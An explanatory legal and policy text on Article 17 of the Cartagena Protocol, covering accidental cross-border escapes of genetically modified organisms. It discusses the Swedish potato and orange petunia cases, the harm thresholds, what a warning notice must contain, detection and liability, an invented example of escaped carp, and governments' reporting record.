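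The Swedish case is better documented. In August 2010, staff of BASF Plant Science, a subsidiary of the German chemical company BASF, were inspecting fields of Amflora in northern Sweden. Amflora is a potato modified for its starch, and the European Union had approved it that March. PotatoPro's *BASF indentifies cause of Amadea and Amflora starch potato mingling* (2010) reported that the staff found 47 plants of Amadea, a second modified potato, among the Amflora. Amadea was not approved for cultivation, and the European Commission was "greatly concerned", according to CHEManager's *EU Asks BASF to Explain Genetically Modified Potato Found in Sweden* (2010). BASF told the Swedish authority at the end of August, so Sweden's duty to warn, if it had one, could not have begun much before then.

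Potato plants do not spread far by themselves, but the harvest from these fields was meant for planting elsewhere. Bionity's *BASF Plant Science identifies case of low level comingling in Amflora fields* (2010) noted that the fields were for seed multiplication. Farmers were also growing Amflora on 150 hectares in the Czech Republic and 15 in Germany, and until somebody traced the mistake, officials had reason to wonder whether Amadea had already reached those fields. BASF announced on 24 September that the two varieties had shared a space early in seed production, and that the Czech and German potatoes came from separate seed lots. It said it would discard the harvest from about 16 hectares in Sweden.

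Sweden immediately told the other EU countries that were growing the potato. It did not post anything on the Biosafety Clearing-House or inform countries outside the EU, on the grounds that the mix-up posed no environmental risk and no risk of a transboundary movement. The second reason is slightly at odds with alerting the other growing countries, though Sweden may simply have wanted them to check for the same fault. The first reason is stronger. If it was correct, Article 17 did not require Sweden to warn anyone, so telling its EU partners went beyond the Protocol's requirements. Sweden could have told all other countries too by posting a short notice.

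### What counts as likely and significant harm

The International Law Commission describes "significant" harm as more than detectable, but not necessarily "serious" or "substantial". The harm must have a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards. The Commission admits that the word also involves a value judgement, which can change as people come to care more about a particular resource. Mackenzie and colleagues adopt this account for Article 17.

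The Protocol covers fewer kinds of harm than the Commission's rules, which include damage to industry, property and agriculture in another state. Article 17 covers adverse effects on biodiversity, taking human health into account. If a neighbouring country loses export contracts because of stray modified rice, but its wildlife and people are unharmed, Article 17 does not require a warning, however large the loss.

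"Likely" is the more troublesome word, because Article 17 neither gives it a probability nor ties it to the size of the harm. In ordinary speech, "likely" usually means more probable than not. The International Law Commission avoids this difficulty by defining risk to include both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm.

One escaped organism might have a 60% chance of slightly thinning a common wild grass across the border, and another a 5% chance of wiping out the only wild relative of a major crop. Under the everyday meaning of "likely", a government would have to warn its neighbour about the first organism if the thinning counted as significant, but would not have to warn it about the second. The Commission's approach would, sensibly, require a warning about the second.

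The 2010 supplementary treaty on liability uses a more flexible phrase, calling for measures to prevent damage when there is a "sufficient likelihood" of it. What counts as sufficient can depend on how serious the damage could be. A government could read "likely" in Article 17 the same way, but the wording doesn't require this. The Protocol also has nothing like the set of questions that governments must work through when deciding whether to report a disease outbreak to the World Health Organization.

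### Judging harm in somebody else's country

Article 17 does not specify who decides whether harm is likely. In practice the State of origin decides, because it has to send the warning and usually has the facts first. But the harm in question is harm "in such States", meaning the affected ones, and the International Law Commission observes that an affected State may know better than anyone what could damage it. An affected State may therefore not hear of the escape until the State of origin, which lacks that knowledge, has decided that harm is likely.

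The orange petunias that came to light in 2017 show the problem, though they were probably harmless. Petunias do not naturally produce the orange pigment, but in the 1980s German researchers added a maize gene that enabled them to. Plants with the same modification later entered commercial breeding, although nobody has established how. In 2015 a plant scientist noticed orange petunias outside Helsinki railway station, and tests later found the maize gene in them. Finland's food safety authority called for the removal of eight varieties in April 2017. By then growers had unknowingly been selling modified petunias in many countries for years.

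After Finland's alert, Dutch inspectors asked COGEM, the Netherlands' expert advisers on genetic modification, about the risk. COGEM's advice, which appears in Seed World's *Unauthorised GM Garden Petunia Varieties with Orange Flowers* (2017), was that the risk was negligible, largely because most self-sown petunias die in winter and the plant seems unable to form lasting populations in Europe. COGEM also saw no reason to think that the new colour or an added gene for antibiotic resistance would make the plants fitter. Sellers had already sold more than a million of the orange petunias, and COGEM knew of no wild populations of them. It gave this advice before anyone knew where the plants came from or had detailed information about the inserted DNA.

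The argument about winter does not work everywhere. Australia had imported modified petunias since 2013, and its gene technology regulator (OGTR) assessed the risk itself in *Inadvertent dealings with petunia genetically modified for altered flower colour* (2017). Petunias can seed themselves in warm, humid climates, and wind can carry the seeds, which weigh about a tenth of a milligram. Some petunias already grow wild in northern New South Wales and southern Queensland, and in New South Wales they are a minor weed that warrants control. Even so, the regulator also found the risk negligible, because the added genes were not expected to make petunias weedier or more toxic. Australia also has no native species of petunia, or of the closely related genus *Calibrachoa*, for them to cross with.

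The two assessments agree, which is reassuring about the plants themselves, but the Australian regulator could not have reached its conclusion by copying the Dutch one. Neither assessment would settle the matter for southern Brazil, where wild petunias are native. Flower colour helps determine which animals pollinate them, so an assessor there would want to know whether the orange trait could pass into wild plants and change their pollinators. It might well make no difference, but a European government that reasoned only from European winters would not have considered the question.

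One Party explained in its report that the petunias and some modified aquarium fish were unlikely to have significant adverse effects on biodiversity. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2024 review does not name this Party, but Denmark gave the same explanation in almost the same words when it reported illegal movements. Estonia reached a similar conclusion. Slovakia also thought the plants could not do significant harm, but still informed the public and the European Commission. Germany and the Netherlands recorded the petunias on the Biosafety Clearing-House as illegal movements, which avoided the question of harm.

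It was also unclear which country should have sent a warning. The plants found in Finland came from Dutch and German companies, but every country where people planted them outdoors also had its own releases. Other authorities told Slovakia that modified petunias had come from Slovakia, and Slovak investigators concluded that the plants had probably originated outside the EU. When the same organism is on sale in dozens of countries, each may be both a State of origin and an affected State, and each can reasonably expect another country to give the first warning.

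General international law offers a partial safeguard. The International Law Commission puts a heavier burden of proof on the state of origin than on the states that complain, so a government that stayed silent should be able to show how it decided that harm was unlikely. This helps only after the affected state has learned of the escape another way.

### Precaution and the word "likely"

The Protocol's precautionary approach, under which governments should not wait for proof, seems to be in tension with a threshold of "likely" harm, which appears to require at least some evidence. Mackenzie and colleagues would use precaution to interpret "likely", particularly where the escape may affect a centre of origin, the region where a crop was first domesticated and where its wild relatives often still grow.

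There is a respectable argument against using precaution to widen Article 17. The Protocol's most specific precautionary provisions concern imports, and let a country protect itself by refusing an LMO even when the science is uncertain. Widening Article 17 would instead place a duty on one government for the benefit of another, and the article contains no precautionary wording. If every uncertainty were treated as likely harm, the duty would also no longer be limited to harmful organisms, since nobody has tested any LMO in every environment it might reach.

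Precaution can play a more modest role without deleting the word "likely". Under the Protocol's annex on risk assessment, a government should not automatically treat a lack of scientific knowledge as showing either a particular level of risk or an absence of risk. A State of origin with no information about an organism's effects in a neighbouring country therefore cannot honestly report that harm there is unlikely, only that it does not know. If the organism could also plausibly do serious damage, for example because a wild relative grows across the border, the better course is to warn the neighbour and explain what is uncertain. If nobody can suggest how the harm would occur, uncertainty alone should not be enough to require a warning.

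### The case for a high threshold

The International Law Commission expects countries to tolerate effects from their neighbours that fall below the "significant" level. Countries affect each other constantly, so without such a limit governments would owe notices about almost everything, and the officials receiving them would soon stop reading carefully. A warning can also hurt the country that sends it. In March 2005 the United States told the European Commission about the accidental release of Bt10, an unauthorised modified maize. The Commission then asked EU members for controls to keep it out, according to Times Higher Education's *Commission seeks clarification on Bt10 from US authorities and Syngenta*. A government that expects this reaction has an understandable reason not to report the escape of an organism it believes is harmless.

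Some simple arithmetic helps to show how high the threshold ought to be. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *B* the damage that a warning would avoid if the organism is harmful, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. A warning is worth sending when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means when *p* is greater than

*C* / (*B* + *C*)

If a false alarm does as much harm as a useful warning prevents, the threshold is 50%, close to the everyday meaning of "likely". If the warning prevents twenty times as much harm as a false alarm does, the threshold falls to just under 5%. Early action against an organism that multiplies can prevent a great deal of harm, so a threshold of 50% will often be much too high. Frequent false alarms would weaken this argument by making each warning less useful, but few governments are likely to have received enough of them for that to matter.

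The neighbour gets most of *B*, the benefit of a warning, while the State of origin bears much of *C* through lost trade and embarrassment. A government that considers only its own losses will want to be nearly certain before it warns anyone, and Article 17 lets that government make the first judgement.

The petunias also suggest that not warning other countries under Article 17 does little to protect trade. By early June 2017 the United States had put 35 petunia varieties on a list requiring import authorisation, according to Greenhouse Grower's *Genetically Modified Petunia Update* (2017). In Britain the NFU, the farmers' union for England and Wales, expected growers to lose sales and royalties even though it saw "no risk to the public or the environment". The losses arose because the plants were modified and unauthorised, and would have been much the same whether or not anyone thought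 the petunias dangerous enough for a warning.

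## What the warning must say and what follows it

A government that accepts that an escape is likely to do significant harm abroad must warn the countries at risk and begin consulting them at once. Under Article 17, as the Convention on Biological Diversity sets it out, each Party "shall take appropriate measures to notify" the states at risk, and the State of origin "shall immediately consult" them about how to respond. The notice "should include" five items. In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty, while "should" is usually closer to strong advice, so a government that sends an incomplete notice is in a safer legal position than one that refuses to consult.

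### Who hears, and how fast

Posting a warning on the Biosafety Clearing-House does not replace telling the states at risk directly, because nobody is required to monitor the register overnight. Article 17 also calls for notifying international organisations where appropriate. It does not name them, but Mackenzie and colleagues suggest the UN Environment Programme, the Food and Agriculture Organization and regional bodies.

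A Party receives the warning through its contact point. A state outside the Protocol need not have one, and the treaty does not specify whom to notify there. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that such states name a contact point voluntarily. Without one, the sender has to go through an embassy or guess which ministry to contact.

The warning is due "as soon as the Party knows", with no limit in hours or days. In principle this is stricter than a 24-hour deadline, since a government that can give the warning within an hour must do so. But it is harder to enforce, because without a fixed deadline that it can clearly be seen to have missed, a government can nearly always find a reason why it did not know enough to give the warning sooner.

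Each government may choose which office sends warnings. Mackenzie and colleagues assume that a warning must be in writing, although neighbours can agree on a faster method. Because the duty is to "take appropriate measures", a careful government whose e-mail does not arrive has probably not broken the rule, but a government that never assigned an office to send warnings probably has.

### The five items

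The notice should contain:

- available information on the estimated quantity of the organism and its relevant characteristics or traits;
- the circumstances and estimated date of the release, and how people use the organism in the State of origin;
- any available information on possible harm to biodiversity, taking human health into account, and on possible ways to manage the risk;
- any other relevant information;
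- a point of contact.

The words "available" and "estimated" remove the main excuse for delay, because a government that has not finished counting can send a rough figure and correct it later. The organism's use is worth knowing because a crop on commercial sale will usually have a published risk assessment and a tested detection method, but an experimental strain may have neither.

Governments post their notices using a standard form, the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Common Format for Registering Information in the BCH*. It divides the five items into eight fields, one of which is the place of the release, and lets a government amend a published notice. An official known as the national focal point must validate each record before it appears, so a notice could be delayed if that official is away.

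The form requires surprisingly little information about accidental crossings. None of the eight fields on them is marked as mandatory, but a government reporting an illegal movement must identify the organism or state that it could not. The form omits the identification section for accidental crossings and has no field for a detection method, though a government can give one under "other relevant information" or in the document it must attach. Adding a field for the detection method would be an easy improvement.

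Article 17 does not prescribe a format or language for a warning sent directly to another state. Mackenzie and colleagues infer from the general duty to cooperate that the information should arrive in a form the receiving state can use.

### Consultation

Mackenzie and colleagues think the State of origin must offer consultations when it sends the notice, and take part in good faith with a real intention of reaching agreement. If several states are at risk, a joint consultation may be more practical. The talks may have to continue throughout the emergency and afterwards, in case previously unnoticed effects appear.

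An affected state chooses what to do on its own territory, so the state of origin helps mainly by answering questions. The people who made the organism know when it breeds, what it eats and which poisons it can survive.

The duty to consult also makes up for much of the weakness of "should include". A government might send one line saying that some modified fish had escaped, and argue that the five items are only advice. But if it then refused to give the date or the number of fish, it could hardly claim to be enabling its neighbour to determine a response. Because the duty to consult is firm, it in effect makes the important items compulsory, at least once the neighbour asks for them.

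Mackenzie and colleagues write that states must also offer any assistance that would minimise the harm. This reading of Article 17 is hard to reconcile with the drafting history, because the negotiators removed a provision on emergency assistance in 1998. The argument is stronger if it rests on general international law and the parent convention.

### Emergency measures for a plant, a fish and an insect

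The Protocol has no list of emergency measures. What is feasible depends mostly on the organism and on how soon people start.

If the escaped organism is a plant, crews can pull it up or mow it before it flowers, collect any seed, and return for several years to remove seedlings that grow from dormant seed. Oilseed rape can sprout from seed that fell ten years earlier. Crews also need the notice's description of the trait, because if the modification lets the plant survive a particular herbicide, spraying that herbicide will only remove the plant's competitors.

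Fish in a pond are fairly easy to deal with because people can drain the water or add a poison such as rotenone. Rotenone also kills other fish, which may include the ones the measure was meant to protect. In a river, the options are barriers, nets, electric currents that stun fish, and rewards for anglers who hand in their catch. In the open sea, people are unlikely to recapture many fish after the first few days.

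A government can fight an escaped insect with traps and insecticide, and by removing breeding sites such as standing water for mosquitoes or fallen fruit for fruit flies. It can also stop people from taking fruit or plants out of the area. If a factory already breeds sterile males of the same species, releasing them in large numbers can leave the escaped insects with few fertile mates. These measures would not reliably stop a gene drive that had established itself.

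Each government normally carries out the measures on its own territory, or orders a company to do so, because the State of origin's crews cannot cross the border without permission. Article 17 does not mention cost. Unless another rule or agreement applies, each country pays for its own measures, even if it had no part in the escape.

Planning in advance saves time. The parent convention encourages joint contingency plans. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements of living modified organisms (Article 17)* (2012), the Parties urged governments without a mechanism for emergency measures to set one up.

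### Finding the organism

A modified fish or maize plant often looks the same as its ordinary relatives, and a country can't remove the modified ones if it can't tell them apart. Laboratories usually identify them with the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. Choosing that stretch requires knowing the genetic sequence. The best target is the join where the inserted DNA meets the organism's own, because that join is normally unique to one modification. Tests for widely used inserted parts can show that a plant is modified, but not which modified crop it is, because many share those parts.

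The laboratory also needs reference material, a sample known to contain the modification, to test alongside the unknown samples. If the reference sample gives no signal, the test has failed, and a negative result for a wild fish doesn't show that the fish is unmodified.

In *Article 17* (2014), the environmental group Ecoropa told the Parties that a sequence was not enough and that developers should have to provide control samples. Laboratories do need controls, but they depend on the developer slightly less than Ecoropa suggests, because a laboratory that has the sequence can have a short piece of matching DNA made and use that as its control. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a government laboratory in Thailand made its own reference material for a modified wheat, MON71800, from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Germany's national reference laboratory has also produced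 certified material when needed. But making a control takes skill and time, and a plasmid cannot show whether the laboratory is extracting DNA properly from wheat grains or fish fins.

Even a perfect test can miss a rare organism. If a fraction *f* of a population is modified, and a laboratory tests *n* individuals chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one modified individual is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

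For a 95% chance of finding at least one modified individual, the sample size *n* has to be roughly 3/*f*, where *f* is the modified share of the population. This is about 300 individuals if the share is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. The estimated quantity in the notice therefore helps the affected state decide how many samples to collect and when a run of negative results is reassuring.

### Confidentiality, and what the Parties have asked developers to supply

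Developers may regard a genetic sequence as a trade secret. The Protocol's article on confidentiality lets whoever gives notice of a planned shipment mark information as confidential, and requires governments to protect it. Some negotiators had argued against such an article, partly because secrecy might hamper a country facing an emergency.

It is unclear how the article applies to an escape because, as Mackenzie and colleagues observe, it mainly concerns a "notifier" and a "Party of import", and an accidental crossing has neither. The article also lists information that nobody may treat as confidential: the notifier's name and address, a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment, and "any methods and plans for emergency response". A government could reasonably argue that the last item includes a detection method, since nobody can respond to an escape they cannot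 detect. A company could reply that the list does not mention sequences and that it only has to provide a "general description".

The company's commercial worry is legitimate but should seldom prevent disclosure. A test needs only a short stretch of DNA around the point where the inserted DNA joins the organism's own, and this reveals little about how to make the organism. The European Union already requires a detection method and control samples before it approves a modified crop for food or feed. If some of the information is sensitive, the State of origin can leave it out of the public notice and send it directly to the affected State's laboratory, on condition that the laboratory keeps it secret.

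The Parties have addressed the problem repeatedly, but only by encouraging action. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures (Article 17)* (2014) encouraged governments to ensure that notifiers supply everything needed to detect and identify an organism, including where to obtain reference material. This passage does not change the confidentiality article, and it probably refers to notifications of planned shipments. The 2016 document of the same title encouraged governments and organisations to post detection methods on the register, especially validated ones.

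The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2018) contains the request that best fits an escape. In the context of Article 17, the Parties encouraged each other to require the responsible operator to provide information on reference materials or access to them. This applies only "in accordance with national legislation", so a country whose laws don't let regulators require this need not change them.

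Four years later, the Parties still listed a lack of accessible reference materials among the obstacles, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Detection and identification of living modified organisms* (2022). In 2024 they addressed developers directly. A Convention draft, in square brackets, would have encouraged developers to "share transparently" their detection methods for new organisms. The adopted text, the Convention's *Detection and identification of living modified organisms* (2024), encourages them to share "as appropriate", which lets a company decide that sharing is not appropriate. The same decision notes that newer laboratory techniques are expensive and that some developing countries cannot get the chemicals for them.

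Since then the practical work has been mostly training. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Overview of activities for Parties and observers in the 2025-2026 biennium* lists a workshop on detection and the role of customs officers, held in Ljubljana in September 2025, and a call for technical documents on new methods in early 2026. This work will help laboratories that already have a sequence to work from.

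### The European Union's rule

The Protocol allows a Party to protect biodiversity more strictly than it requires, as the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1946/2003* (2003) states. Article 14 of the regulation, *Unintentional Transboundary Movement of GMOs*, does so in several ways. As adopted in 2003, it begins with a duty to take appropriate measures to prevent accidental crossings, which the Protocol has in a separate article. When an escape meets the Protocol's harm threshold, the member state must also take measures to inform the public, and must inform the European Commission and all other member states, whether or not the organism threatens them.

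Informing the public could matter a great deal, because anglers, gardeners and farmers are likely to see an escaped organism before an inspector does. If the State of origin tells every member state, it doesn't have to guess which ones are at risk. That would be difficult in a market where plants and animals cross most borders without a check.

The European Union copied the five items into an annex almost word for word, and the notice "shall include" them. The annex still requires only "available" information about the organism and its possible effects, which limits what "shall" adds. But a member state has to give the circumstances and estimated date of the release, because the annex does not qualify those in the same way.

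The EU kept the Protocol's threshold, so a government that thinks harm unlikely owes no warning under Article 14, even to other member states. Other EU laws on modified organisms may still require one. Article 14 places duties on governments, not on the company that lost the organism.

### Making the operator act and pay

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, the 2010 treaty on liability, deals with duties on companies. It expressly covers damage from the unintentional movements addressed in Article 17. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, it has been in force since 5 March 2018. Its text is in the Convention's *International rules and procedures in the field of liability and redress*.

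An "operator" is anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, which under national law can include the permit holder, developer, producer, exporter or carrier. When damage occurs, governments must require the operator to inform the competent authority immediately, evaluate the damage and take "response measures". These are reasonable actions to prevent, contain or reduce the damage and then to restore biodiversity, if possible to its earlier condition or the nearest equivalent. If damage is sufficiently likely without timely action, the operator must act before it happens.

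The competent authority has to identify the operator and decide which measures the operator should take. It may also carry out the measures itself, particularly if the operator fails to, and then recover the cost. An official can order the measures, so nobody has to win a lawsuit before they begin, though the operator must be able to challenge the decision. These rules are much closer to what some governments wanted in the 1990s than anything in Article 17.

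The treaty still leaves a lot to national law. Governments may exempt operators for natural disasters, war or any other reason they "deem fit", and may limit both the time for claims and the amount. According to *Nagoya-KL Supplementary Protocol* (Nijar and Gan, 2012), one of the last questions the negotiators settled was whether operators must hold insurance or other financial security. Nijar negotiated for Malaysia and wanted a strong regime. Governments kept the right to require such security but accepted no duty to do so, and they asked for a study. If nobody covers the costs, the Parties may consider further compensation measures, but they did not create a fund.

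There is also a gap where support for Article 17 is most needed, because the operator's express duty to inform the authority begins only "in the event of damage". A company that discovers an escape before any damage occurs may have to take measures to avoid damage, but it has no express duty under the treaty to tell anyone. Governments that want early reports have to require them in their own laws or permits.

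Recovering money across a border may be harder still. The operator and its bank account are often in the State of origin, not the affected State, and the Supplementary Protocol contains no procedure for enforcing one country's order in another.

### An invented example: carp in a flooded river

The following escape and countries are invented. Upland, Lowland and Delta lie along one river, in that order. Upland and Lowland are Parties to the Cartagena Protocol, but Delta is not. Lowland has also joined the Supplementary Protocol. A company in Upland keeps 1,800 modified carp in a research pond 80 kilometres upstream of the border with Lowland.

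| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March, about 03:00 | Floodwater flows over the pond wall and carries fish into the river. |
| 06:40 | A worker finds the damage. Staff block the gap and start counting the remaining fish. |
| 08:15 | The company telephones Upland's biosafety authority, as its licence requires. Upland now knows of the release. |
| 10:00 | Officials calculate that the floodwater, moving at about one metre a second, will take some 22 hours to reach Lowland. |
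| 10:45 | Upland telephones Lowland's contact point and e-mails the notice. It sends the same notice to Delta's embassy and posts it on the Biosafety Clearing-House. |
| 13:00 | The three governments hold their first call. |
| 18:30 | Lowland closes the sluices that let river water into its marshes. |
| 4 March | Upland amends the notice: 640 fish are missing. |
| 5 March | A courier delivers the detection method and frozen tissue to Lowland's laboratory. |
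| 7 March | The laboratory confirms the first modified carp, caught six kilometres inside Lowland. |
| 7 March to 10 May | Crews in Upland and Lowland net side channels and pay anglers for carp. |
| Mid-May | The water becomes warm enough for carp to breed. |

Upland's officials had little difficulty with the harm threshold. Their own risk assessment, from before they licensed the pond, had concluded that fertile fish reaching Lowland's marshes would probably breed with a threatened wild carp there. They did not wait for the count to finish. The first notice, using the register's eight fields, read:

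| Field | Upland's entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Research fish farm in Upland, 80 km upstream of the border with Lowland |
| Quantity and traits | Between 500 and 800 common carp, about 900 g each. An added growth-hormone gene makes them grow faster than ordinary carp. About 98% are sterile. |
| Circumstances | Floodwater flowed over a pond wall. Staff have blocked the gap. |
| Estimated date | 3 March, about 03:00 |
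| Use in Upland | Research in containment only. No approval for sale or release. |
| Possible harm and risk management | Fertile fish may breed with threatened wild carp in Lowland's marshes from May. Effects of the gene in wild fish are unknown. Nobody has assessed the fish as food, so people should not eat them. Closing the marsh sluices tonight may keep most fish out. We advise against fish poison, which would kill the wild carp. |
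| Other information | The fish have no visible mark. A DNA test and tissue samples are available. We will update the count tomorrow and propose a call at 13:00 today. |
| Contact | Duty officer, Upland biosafety authority. The attached document has a telephone number that somebody answers day and night. |

The advice about the sluices was the most valuable part of the notice. Lowland had roughly 14 hours before the floodwater would reach the border at about one in the morning, and closing the sluices took fewer than eight. A complete notice the next afternoon would have been more accurate, but by then the first fish might already have been in the marshes.

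The laboratory could start quickly because Upland's licence had required the company to deposit a detection method and tissue samples before it stocked the pond. Without the deposit, Lowland's scientists would have had to wait for the company or find a modified fish and work out its DNA themselves. The company asked the governments to keep the sequence off the public register, and Lowland agreed.

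Lowland then had to find out whether any of the escaped carp had entered the marshes before the sluices closed. About 60,000 wild carp live there. If all 640 escaped fish had got in, testing 300 carp would almost certainly have found at least one of them. If only 64 had, the laboratory would have needed to test about 2,800 for a 95% chance of finding one. It tested 2,800, mixing tissue from ten fish at a time to save money, and found none, though fewer than 64 could still have been there.

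By 10 May crews and anglers had recovered 488 of the missing fish, which left 152. If 2% of those were fertile, about three fish could still breed. Even three could matter, because one female can lay more than a hundred thousand eggs. The two governments agreed to test young carp every autumn for three years. Delta found no modified fish but asked to see the test results.

Lowland spent the equivalent of $310,000. Its authority identified the company as the operator and sent it a bill under the law that implements the Supplementary Protocol. That law limits recovery to $250,000, so Lowland's taxpayers paid the other $60,000. The company had no property in Lowland and disputed the cost of the autumn surveys. To collect the disputed amount, Lowland would have to persuade a court in Upland to enforce the bill.

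## How countries have used the duty

Upland's notice to its neighbours is invented. In April 2024, more than twenty years after the Protocol came into force, the Biosafety Clearing-House had no real notices of accidental crossings. Governments had nevertheless told the treaty's secretariat about releases that may have crossed a border, and about modified organisms that had reached them from abroad. They probably posted no notices mainly because they thought most of these organisms were harmless and because many governments neglect to post information to the Clearing-House, whatever the subject.

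### What governments have reported

Each Party must regularly fill in a questionnaire on how it carries out the Protocol. By the end of 2011, 143 Parties had submitted their second reports. In these, Parties stated how often they had received information about an occurrence that led, or may have led, to a modified organism accidentally crossing into or out of their territory. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2012 analysis, 133 had never received any such information. Nine had, two of them more than ten times.

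Eight of those nine answered further questions. Two had notified the affected states every time, and six had notified nobody. One had always consulted the affected states immediately, one had done so in some cases, and six never had. Four of the six that never consulted anyone were in the group of Western European and similar countries, so poverty can't fully explain the lack of consultation.

Some of the six may not have broken the rule, because the question also covered organisms coming in, which they had no duty to warn anyone about, and it left out the harm threshold. Zambia, one of the few Parties to describe a case, told the exporter about an accidental release but did not notify other states or report it to the register.

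By August 2016, 124 of the 170 Parties had submitted third reports, according to *Analysis of Information Contained in the Third National Reports* (2016) by the Secretariat of the parent Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD). Reportedly, 119 of those 124 Parties had received no information about a modified organism possibly crossing a border.

The fourth reports are more revealing because the secretariat compared them with the register. In a 2024 review of 145 Parties, the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity found seven that reported releases on their territory that had led, or might have led, to an accidental crossing. Each reported between one and four releases. Three of the seven had information about the releases but had not notified the states at risk or the register, and one had notified them in some cases. The other three said they had always notified both, but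 the secretariat found no record from any of them in the register.

Those three answers may have been honest. An official may have ticked "always" after telling the neighbours and forgotten that the question also covered the register. A government may also have posted information in the wrong category, as at least one had done with its decisions on releasing LMOs.

Fifteen Parties also knew of accidental crossings into their own territory. No country had posted a notice about any of them.

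By June 2026, 135 Parties had submitted their fifth reports, according to the *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026). The Committee observed that in "numerous instances" governments had reported illegal and unintentional crossings but had not shared them through the Clearing-House. It gave no separate figure for the unintentional ones. The report does not settle whether any government had posted an Article 17 notice since 2024, but posting them had clearly not become routine.

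### Contact points and the Compliance Committee

Governments have made much more progress in naming somebody to receive a warning. When the Parties set a baseline for their 2011–2020 plan, only 71 of 161 Parties (44%) had a contact point for Article 17 on the register. By 2020, 133 of 171 (78%) had one, according to the CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review* (2020). In June 2026 the Compliance Committee asked for reminders to 25 Parties that had still not supplied one, which leaves at most 148 of 173 Parties (about 86%) with a contact point.

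Brazil, one of the 25, grows more modified crops than any other Party and borders nine other countries. If Paraguay had to warn Brazil about an escape, it could probably find the right ministry overnight, because the two governments deal with each other constantly. A government that had to warn Nauru or the Marshall Islands, which are also on the list, might take longer.

The Committee's methods suit this kind of problem. Anyone can see from the register that a contact point is missing, and the secretariat can keep writing to the government until it supplies one. Three Parties supplied theirs between the Committee's two most recent meetings. Missing national reports are just as easy to spot. In 2024 the Parties formally cautioned Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea for not submitting theirs, and Belize and Libya have since submitted them with international funding.

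All the individual cases before the Cartagena Protocol Compliance Committee in June 2026 concerned missing reports or missing national laws, and none concerned a failure to warn. A missing warning is much harder to notice than a missing report or law, because the Committee would first have to know about the escape.

The same bias affects how the Parties measure the treaty's success. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* lists the indicators for the current evaluation, including the share of Parties with a contact point and the share with measures to prevent and address illegal and accidental crossings. None of the indicators measures how many warnings governments send or how long they take to send them. A raw count would be hard to interpret, though, since a country with no dangerous escapes should send none.

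The Committee recommended that the Parties urge governments to post all the information the Protocol requires, specifically mentioning illegal and accidental crossings. A preparatory meeting approved its text on the wider review in August 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) reports that the Parties adopted eight decisions under the Protocol in Yerevan on 23 October. It lists compliance and reporting among the subjects of that day's decisions under the convention and its two protocols. Even if the Parties accepted the Committee's wording in full, they only urged governments to do what the Protocol already requires.

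### How far to trust the reports

Governments reported nearly all these figures about themselves, and where the secretariat can check their answers, they are often wrong. In the second reports, 93 Parties said they had put their Article 17 contact details on the register, but the baseline count of the register found only 71. Even allowing for some months between the two counts, about twenty governments seem to have been wrong about an entry they could easily have checked.

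In the second reports, 23 Parties reported taking emergency measures in response to information about a release, although only nine reported receiving such information. This may be partly because the question about receiving information covered only the reporting period, while the one about emergency measures apparently had no time limit. Some governments may also have counted measures against illegal imports.

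The Parties that send no report are probably not typical. In 2016 the secretariat had received reports from 86% of Parties in the Western group but only 47% of small island states. Countries with few biosafety staff are less likely to report and less likely to notice an escape, so the totals probably miss some crossings.

The totals may also be too high, because several governments may have reported the same trade in modified petunias as separate crossings. The 15 Parties that knew of organisms entering their territory could therefore be describing only a handful of events. The change from nine Parties in 2011 to 15 in the fourth reports does not show a rise, because the questions differed. The earlier one asked about information a government had received on crossings in either direction, and the later one asked whether it had become aware of a crossing into its territory.

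### Harmless escapes, and escapes that nobody noticed

Governments that explain their silence usually say the organism was harmless. Denmark and Estonia said this about their petunias and aquarium fish, and the United Kingdom told the secretariat that its own fish cases had posed no harm to health or the environment. This explanation is plausible because most modified organisms in commercial use are crops, and crops such as maize and soya do badly without a farmer. There is also no well-known case of an accidentally exported LMO devastating another country's wildlife, and a country that had suffered such damage would have good reason to complain publicly.

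However, only a few governments gave an explanation, and those that did were judging their own cases. Harmlessness also doesn't explain why so few Parties posted illegal movements, which they have to post whether or not the organism is dangerous. Of the 28 Parties that said in their fourth reports that they knew of illegal movements, 23 had posted none. The register might therefore have been almost empty even if every accidental escape had been dangerous.

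Governments probably also miss some escapes. Six Parties admitted in 2011 that they had little or no capacity to detect LMOs, and 61 had no measures to prevent accidental crossings. A government that does not try to prevent escapes is unlikely to be looking for them. Venezuela suspected that LMOs were arriving but could not verify it. Indonesia reported that importers of maize and soybeans do not apply for safety assessments because they consider their shipments unmodified, although exporting countries mix modified and ordinary grain.

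Even a country that finds a modified organism may not learn where it came from. In 2019 Costa Rica found maize modified to survive the herbicide glyphosate, located the affected areas with laboratory tests and destroyed the plants. It could not determine the maize's origin, so it could not have asked any particular government why it had not warned Costa Rica.

Poor detection would also help to explain why more Parties reported organisms coming in (15) than going out (seven), since the country of release may never notice an escape that its neighbour later finds. The petunias and the treaty's membership could also explain the difference. The United States, Argentina and Canada grow roughly half of the world's modified crops, and none of them owes a warning under the Protocol. Angola, France, Honduras and the Czech Republic reported that modified organisms had arrived by accident in imports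 of food or seed, and those shipments may have come from countries with no duty to post a warning.

Detection problems cannot account for the seven Parties that reported releases, because those governments knew about them.

### Warnings through other channels

Some governments warn each other without using the register. The best evidence comes from the European Union, whose members have their own procedures for sharing such information. Sweden's alert about its potatoes is one example. In the fourth reports, another Party said it had notified potentially affected states through EU procedures and had posted nothing on the Clearing-House.

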